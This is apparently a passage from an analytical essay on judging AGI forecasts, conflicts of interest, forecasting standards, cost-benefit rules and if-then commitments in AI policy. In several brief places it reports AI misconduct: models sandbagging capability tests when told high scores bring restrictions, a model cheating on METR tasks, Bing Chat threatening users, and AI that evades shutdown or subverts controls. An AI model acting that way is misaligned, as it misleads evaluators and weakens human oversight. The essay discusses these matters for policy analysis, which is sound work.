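The practical tests are whether a person accepts the observations, can name a result that would change their mind, judges welcome and unwelcome evidence by the same standard, and responds honestly to failed predictions. The Effective Altruism Forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes a clear sceptical claim to which these tests can be applied, and adds that AGI will still not be imminent on that date.

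The forecast is testable, since AGI arriving in 2029 would refute it. A definition of AGI would improve it, and "imminent" is somewhat open to interpretation. But later results have weakened the reasons given for it. The writer cited AI's failures on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, puzzle tests that people find easy, and thought progress looked slow and incremental. GPT-6 Astra has since done well on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same series, and Epoch AI compared trends and found that progress had accelerated.

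To pass the other tests, the writer would have to treat these results as evidence. Suppose he was 95% sure that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2030, and he thinks the results are four times as likely if it will arrive by then as if it won't. His odds against arrival should fall from 19:1 to 19:4, which lowers his confidence to about 83%. He can still predict that AGI won't arrive by 2030, but to remain 95% sure he needs reasons that he didn't give in the post.

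In the other camp, Rosenberg claims that AI models are on "a rapid path towards rivaling human professionals across most fields". He accepts the observations, and progress since he wrote has mostly supported him. But he gives no date and no list of professions. If AI still can't do a lawyer's job in 2035, he can say that progress was rapid but needs a little more time. Unlike the sceptical post's forecast, his can't be clearly proved wrong, although there is better evidence for its general direction.

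Rosenberg also applies a double standard. He says that human programmers make mistakes and fix them, so it is unfair to judge AI by its first attempts. That's reasonable, but then he should also treat the sceptics' early errors as first attempts instead of symptoms of grief.

Many sceptical claims have the same fault as his. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport writes that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Unless he adds a date, each year without superintelligence will seem to support him, and only its arrival could show that he is wrong.

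Marcus does give a time limit in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, where he says that AGI is not coming in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, "and never was". As support, he notes that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later and now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast to a date before 2029. Marcus treated the earlier change as evidence, so he should count this one too.

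### Interests and fears

Each side also attributes the other's opinions to money. According to Marcus, materials like *AI 2027* are "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they help the companies raise enormous sums. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed the public's dislike of AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Bender notes that Rosenberg runs an AI company. She herself sells a book called *The AI Con*, and Sacks made his career as a technology founder and investor.

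Interests like these matter when we have to take someone's word. Suppose a chief executive announces that his company will soon build superhuman AI. If he would say so with 80% probability when it is true and 60% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3, and a listener who started at 20% should move to 25%. Now suppose an employee gives up valuable shares to say the same thing. If 5% of employees would do this when the claim is true and 1% when it is false, the ratio is 5 and the listener moves to 56%. (The figures are invented.)

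If the executive would make the announcement whether or not it was true, the listener should keep her estimate at 20% rather than lower it. A financial interest can make a statement useless as evidence, but it doesn't make the statement evidence for the opposite, and the claim may still be true.

An author's interests matter even less when readers can check the argument themselves. Stevens has written extensively that software is evidence for intelligent design, a view that most biologists reject, and he works with an institute known for promoting it. A reader may well distrust him about biology, but can confirm in a few minutes that Rosenberg names no deniers, as Stevens complains.

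The marketing theory doesn't easily explain why some employees resign to warn about AI, since they seem to gain less from the hype. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Prospect suggests that the industry has promoted its myth so successfully that it now believes it. That could be true, and sincere people can be wrong. But someone who treats a company's warnings as marketing and a departing employee's warnings as self-deception can explain away anything insiders might say. Finding out whether the warnings are right requires looking at the reasons for them.

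Similarly, a frightened person might refuse to believe in powerful AI, as Rosenberg thinks, or might exaggerate the danger because it is so vivid. Since fear could produce either mistake, knowing that someone is afraid doesn't tell us which way they are wrong, or whether they are wrong at all. Speakers can help most by disclosing their interests, as Platformer's writer does when he tells readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Readers can then decide how much of his column to take on trust and check the parts that matter most.

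## Standards for stating contested forecasts and acting on them

When a forecaster discloses her interests, readers can better judge how far to trust her. They need to rely less on trust if she also states her assumptions, how unsure she is and what result would show she was wrong. Governments have a harder problem, because they may have to decide whether to act on a forecast long before anyone can check it.

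### What a forecast should state

Nobody can grade the prediction "AGI 2027", because it doesn't define AGI. A better forecast might read as follows (the numbers are invented):

*By 31 December 2027, METR will have published an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours for a model on public sale. I give this a 30% chance, provided no government restricts the training of leading models before then. My 80% range for the longest published horizon is 8 to 100 hours. If METR stops publishing horizons, the forecast is void.*

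The date and the reference to METR form the resolution rule, which lets even an opponent grade the forecast. The condition limits when the forecast applies, so nobody counts it as a failure if a government halts training next year. The range shows how unsure the forecaster is. The last sentence covers what happens if the measure is discontinued. This happened to one question in the survey that Epoch AI analysed, when OpenAI dropped the category that the question was about.

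A forecaster who raises a forecast from 30% to 45% should leave the old number visible, date the new one and give her reasons. She should also say whether the question has changed, since otherwise readers can't tell how much of the shift came from new evidence.

### Probability and confidence

A forecast of 30% could come from thousands of similar cases or from a hunch. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) recommends that the UN's climate assessments treat a finding's probability separately from how well supported it is. It calls the first "likelihood" (an ordinary probability, unlike the likelihood in a likelihood ratio) and the second "confidence", which depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how much experts agree.

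The guidance ties words to ranges of probability. "Likely" means 66 to 100%, "unlikely" means 0 to 33%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0 to 1%. The ranges overlap, so "unlikely" covers both sides' estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2100 in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. Those estimates were 0.12% and 20%, a 170-fold difference, so the word is useless in this dispute and AI forecasters should give numbers.

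Mastrandrea and colleagues expect authors to state the probability of an event only when they have high or very high confidence in it. Where the processes are poorly known, authors should instead describe the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement (low, medium or high), and explain what the outcome depends on. Under this rule, an official assessment of AI catastrophe would report limited evidence and low agreement instead of a probability. But Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask for information about improbable outcomes that would be very large or irreversible, so the assessment would still have to describe the danger.

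Individual forecasters needn't be so strict. Readers learn more from "20%, with limited evidence and low agreement" than from either half alone, because they can see that the number could change a lot.

Several smaller rules would also suit AI forecasts. Members of a group should write down their own estimates before they discuss them, because groups tend to converge and become overconfident. Authors shouldn't use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, so a forecaster who says 50% because she has no idea should say that she has no idea. They should also judge a cause and its effect separately. Someone may be highly confident that an AI able to design new pathogens would be dangerous, and have little idea when anyone will build one. (IPCC author teams have themselves combined the two scales in different ways, often without explaining how, so adopting such rules doesn't guarantee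 that people will follow them.)

### How the main international report compares

The closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies. The report states the conditions for its projections well. It projects that AI could do tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 if the length of tasks it completes 80% of the time keeps doubling every seven months. Starting from half an hour at the end of 2025, that rate reaches three hours in mid-2027, but METR had measured just over three hours by May 2026. The projection was too slow, but readers can see which assumption failed because the report stated the doubling time.

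The report also lists its writers' institutions and the companies that reviewed it, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its sections cover what has changed since the 2025 edition and what evidence is still missing.

The report is weaker on probabilities. It presents four scenarios for AI in 2030, developed with the OECD, ranging from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. It describes all four as plausible but gives no probabilities. That is honest about the lack of consensus, but a planner can't tell whether the fastest scenario has a 2% or a 30% chance. Including the range of forecasters' estimates would have helped, as the report does for a related question. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that, in the next few years, AI would make six years' worth of progress in two, and superforecasters gave 8%.

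One projection also needs a starting date. The summary of the chapter on future capabilities says that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text says about 3,000-fold if it keeps rising fivefold each year. At that rate, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,000-fold takes about five, so different starting dates may explain the gap, but the reader has to guess.

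The report treats loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, roughly as the IPCC guidance prescribes for a poorly understood process. It gives no probability, says that experts disagree, and explains what the outcome depends on. AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy them in settings that gave them the opportunity.

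### A plausible conclusion with poor support

Companies also publish risk assessments, and outsiders can check whether the evidence supports them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in May and concluded that it did not adequately support this claim.

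Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer choices, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating all of it, which could also add to the danger.

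METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By the time of the review, its own tests had indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a survey like this would give a reassuring result 90% of the time if the risk were low and 70% of the time if it were high. The likelihood ratio would be only about 1.3, so a reassuring result would be weak evidence that the risk is low. A company that relied on that result and turned out to be right would have little reason to expect the same method to give the right answer about its next model.

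METR's review of an Anthropic report is a good example of how to publish revisions. Anthropic planned to change the report in response to the review, so METR released both its original review and a version that anticipated the changes, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic first claimed.

### Should governments use these probabilities at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They have no objection to such forecasts as academic work or as a guide for private decisions. But they think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and that a government acting on a probability must be able to explain to the public where it came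 from. They consider three ways of justifying such a probability to a sceptic and reject them all.

**Induction** means estimating a probability from similar past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. No past case is similar enough to an AI catastrophe. People have tried using the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

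**Deduction** means calculating a probability from a trusted model of the world. Scientists can do this for asteroid impacts, even though nobody has observed a catastrophic one. They can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have seen, and use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. The danger from AI depends on technology and politics, for which no comparable model exists.

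Subjective estimates rest on the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers" and point out that they vary widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

A forecaster might offer a good record instead of an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no record can show skill at estimating very small probabilities. They imagine forecaster F, who always gives the true probability, and forecaster G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G's expected Brier score is worse by only

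∫ (0.01 − p)² dp, from p = 0 to p = 0.01, which is 0.01³/3, or about 0.0000003

Luck affects the score on each question far more than this. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion questions to be confident of seeing F come out ahead.

That figure depends on their example, in which F and G answer different questions, nearly all of them about events that aren't rare. A better test would use only rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, and the true chance of each is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance that none happens would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred questions can be enough to detect a large overestimate. But nobody has 300 events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds for the case they care about.

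Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it, and some forecasting platforms use a scoring rule with an unlimited penalty for giving 0% to something that happens, which encourages forecasters to give higher estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, partly because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom.

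### Deciding without a number

A government that rejects these estimates still has to decide whether to restrict AI. If it chooses not to, it acts as though the risk is too small to justify a restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. It is often easier to tell whether a policy raises or lowers a risk than to estimate how large the risk is, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still need to justify their claim to a sceptic.

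Their appeal to reasonable rejection has a similar gap. If reasonable people can believe that the risk is 0.12% or that it is 20%, then restricting development burdens developers because of a belief they can reasonably reject. But permitting it exposes other people to what they reasonably consider a 20% risk, also because of a belief they can reasonably reject. The principle favours the developers only if we already assume that building AI is a freedom and that protection from its dangers is not, and we don't usually make that kind of assumption when someone wants to store explosives next to a neighbour's house.

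*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that we know too little to justify estimates near zero. Nothing in principle prevents people from building superintelligence, so reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. We also can't be confident that humanity would survive it for long. The post concludes that even a 1% chance of such a technology within a decade is enough to call for urgent research and precautions.

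A commenter objected that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any given decade, so the prior should be far below 1%, and that current language models are not a step towards it. The post's writer answered that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade of surprising progress, when a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously, than in a decade chosen at random. This is a good answer, but it relies on evidence rather than on ignorance alone, which might also seem to require a 1% chance that aliens land within five years.

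The argument is stronger when we apply it to what happens after such AI exists. The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100, but only a 0.12% chance of catastrophe by then. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that the sceptics were almost 99.9% confident that such AI would not cause a catastrophe in that time. They may have good reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone. But nobody has experienced this situation, so anyone that confident about it needs reasons beyond there being little evidence of catastrophe, just as someone who says 20% needs reasons for that estimate.

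In a 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a writer who worries about existential risk from AI nevertheless sympathizes with Narayanan and Kapoor's standards. The writer compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they would persuade a sensible person. The writer expects that if governments relaxed their scientific standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to produce thoughtful rules for AI.

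Strict standards take time to meet. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and the IPCC published its first assessment 94 years later. AI is already changing faster than researchers can study it. When METR's researchers studied AI coding tools from late 2025, their earlier trial design stopped working because developers left the study or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI. The essay expresses hope that scientists can reach agreement much faster than they did on climate, since there is now so much AI behaviour to study. If they can't, governments will have to act on weaker evidence or not act at all.

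### Evidence before regulation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work or that do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't choose a side.

Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues, including Narayanan, addressed the problem in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). Seventeen of them had written in a 2024 article that if policymakers want to adopt "highly committal" policies, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They called for research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible, and for a plan that matches policies to different conditions. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which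 cites the *Science* article, argues that this leading machine-learning conference should take charge of building agreement.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting for evidence can prevent it from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Researchers also find some harms much easier to measure than others. And a good record can be misleading if the first failure is a disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. (Engineers had received safety warnings before the last launch, though, so part of the failure was that people ignored evidence they already had.)

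Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to introduce reporting rules now, because those rules produce evidence. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registration of the most advanced systems, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Without legal requirements, companies have an incentive not to document dangers, since an opponent could use the documents against them in court.

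This proposal removes much of the disagreement. Bommasani's group demanded strong evidence for highly committal policies, and a reporting rule hardly counts as one. Their 2024 article also favoured incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that it didn't say what regulators should do about such reporting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which sets out where AI researchers from around the world agree, likewise recommends that policymakers establish reporting by leading developers.

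Besides adding paperwork, however, reporting could help a company's competitors by revealing what speeds up its research. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's report. Casper and colleagues propose giving the authorities the full documents and the public a redacted version, which would address most of this concern but leave outside researchers with less to check.

Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 article had undisclosed links to companies that regulation might affect. One was a vice president at Meta. In October 2024 the group added a note saying that some members had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name them. It should have, especially in an article about policy. Neither the omission nor the comparison Casper and colleagues draw with the tobacco industry's calls for more research refutes the article's argument. The tobacco case shows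 that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic. Whether the article's demand is one depends on what evidence would satisfy the people making it.

### The cost of being wrong

The amount of evidence we need before accepting a claim depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid this judgement, because evidence never makes a claim certain and somebody has to decide when it is strong enough. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim **inductive risk**.

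Heather Douglas showed in 2000 why it is difficult for scientists to report only probabilities and leave the decisions to others. They also have to make choices earlier on, such as how to classify ambiguous data. METR faced such a choice when it scored the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Someone more worried about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm might prefer the rule that gives the longer time horizon, while someone with the opposite worry might prefer the rule that gives the shorter one. The best remedy is to publish both figures, as METR did.

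A simple rule for policy is to act if the loss a measure can be expected to prevent is greater than the measure's cost:

p × e × L > C

Here p is the probability of catastrophe without the measure, e is the share of that risk the measure removes, L is the size of the loss, and C is the cost, including any benefits of AI that people give up. Dividing by L expresses the cost as a share of the loss. The table applies the rule to the collaboration's final estimates of 0.12% and 20%.

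| Cost as a share of the loss | If the measure removes all the risk | If it removes half the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Passes on both estimates | Passes only at 20% |
| 1% | Passes only at 20% | Passes only at 20% |
| 15% | Passes only at 20% | Fails on both |

The two groups should disagree about a fully effective measure only if it costs between 0.12% and 20% of the loss it would prevent. Both should support a cheaper measure and oppose a more expensive one. A government that can't decide between their estimates could pool them. A measure costing 1% of the loss would then be worth adopting, whether the government averaged the probabilities or took the geometric mean of the odds.

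Suppose a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, an invented figure equal to several years of the world's economic output. The cheapest measure in the table would then cost $1 trillion. Reporting rules that cost $1 billion in total would be worthwhile even on the sceptics' estimate if they removed one part in 1,200 of the risk. Halting AI development for years could cost many trillions, and whether that was worthwhile would depend heavily on which estimate the government used.

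The rule is unreliable when its inputs are bad, and L is especially open to abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor warn about reasoning that resembles Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. If someone treats the loss from extinction as infinite by counting everyone who might ever live, any measure with a chance of preventing extinction passes, however large a sacrifice it requires.

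Measures can also create new dangers. On the sceptics' estimate, if a restriction removed the whole 0.12% risk but added a 0.05% risk of an equally bad disaster, its net benefit would be 0.07% of the loss. If it cost 0.1% of the loss, it would fail the cost-benefit test.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The cost rule is slightly more permissive, since a cheap precaution can be worth taking at 0.12% even if reducing that risk is its only benefit. The commenter who challenged them added that policies should also help if the risk is high. A policy that is worth its cost on every estimate may still be far too weak if the true risk is 20%.

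### Agreeing now to act later

Governments and companies can also commit to act only if someone observes a stated result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these "if-then commitments" and notes that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that such frameworks typically take this form. These commitments suit people who accept Toby Ord's case for broad timelines, because they apply whenever the result occurs.

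They also let opponents agree on a policy without agreeing on the risk. If a fully effective measure costs 0.5% of the loss, the median sceptic in the collaboration, who puts the risk at 0.12%, should reject it today. But the sceptics' median estimate was 1% if METR or a similar group found that AI could replicate and evade shutdown, so they could accept a rule that brings in the measure after such a finding. The concerned participants would prefer to start now, but should still prefer the rule to nothing.

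However, if waiting for the finding meant that the measure would remove less than half of the risk, the sceptics would no longer consider it worthwhile. The concerned group also gave only a 25% chance that the finding would come by 2030, and put the risk at 25% if it did. The product, about 6%, is only a quarter of the group's overall estimate at that stage, so a measure triggered by this finding alone would leave most of the risk they fear uncovered.

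For a commitment to work, people on both sides must be able to tell whether the result has occurred. Even careful evaluators can struggle with this. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, while Anthropic thought they had not. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that could make such disputes easier to settle, including how researchers divide their time, how companies distribute their computing power, and how often AI systems subvert their developers' instructions or controls. Companies could report the sensitive figures confidentially to governments.

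Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together because none is reliable alone. If AI made more high-stakes decisions while people also found more defects in its research work, that would be more worrying than either change by itself. Using several measures also gives some protection against misleading tests. In some experiments, models scored lower on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use, and a rule that imposes restrictions after a high score creates the same situation.

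The trigger also has to come early enough to leave time for a response. Suppose a government needs a year to put its response in place, and experts think AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 400 hours. If horizons double every seven months, they grow about 3.3-fold in a year, so the trigger should be about 120 hours. If they double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold, and the trigger should be 40 hours. A government that set the trigger at 120 hours would have only about six months to prepare if the faster pace turned out to be right. It could protect itself by setting the trigger low and making the first step cheap, such as drafting the rules and hiring inspectors.

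An independent body should decide whether the condition for a promised action has been met, and the law should then require that action. A company that has promised to pause will face the most pressure to reinterpret its promise when the condition is met, because its models will then be at their most valuable. The commitment should also include conditions for lifting the restriction, such as a stated period of tests and real use without serious incidents. Otherwise sceptics have good reason to fear that a temporary measure will become permanent.
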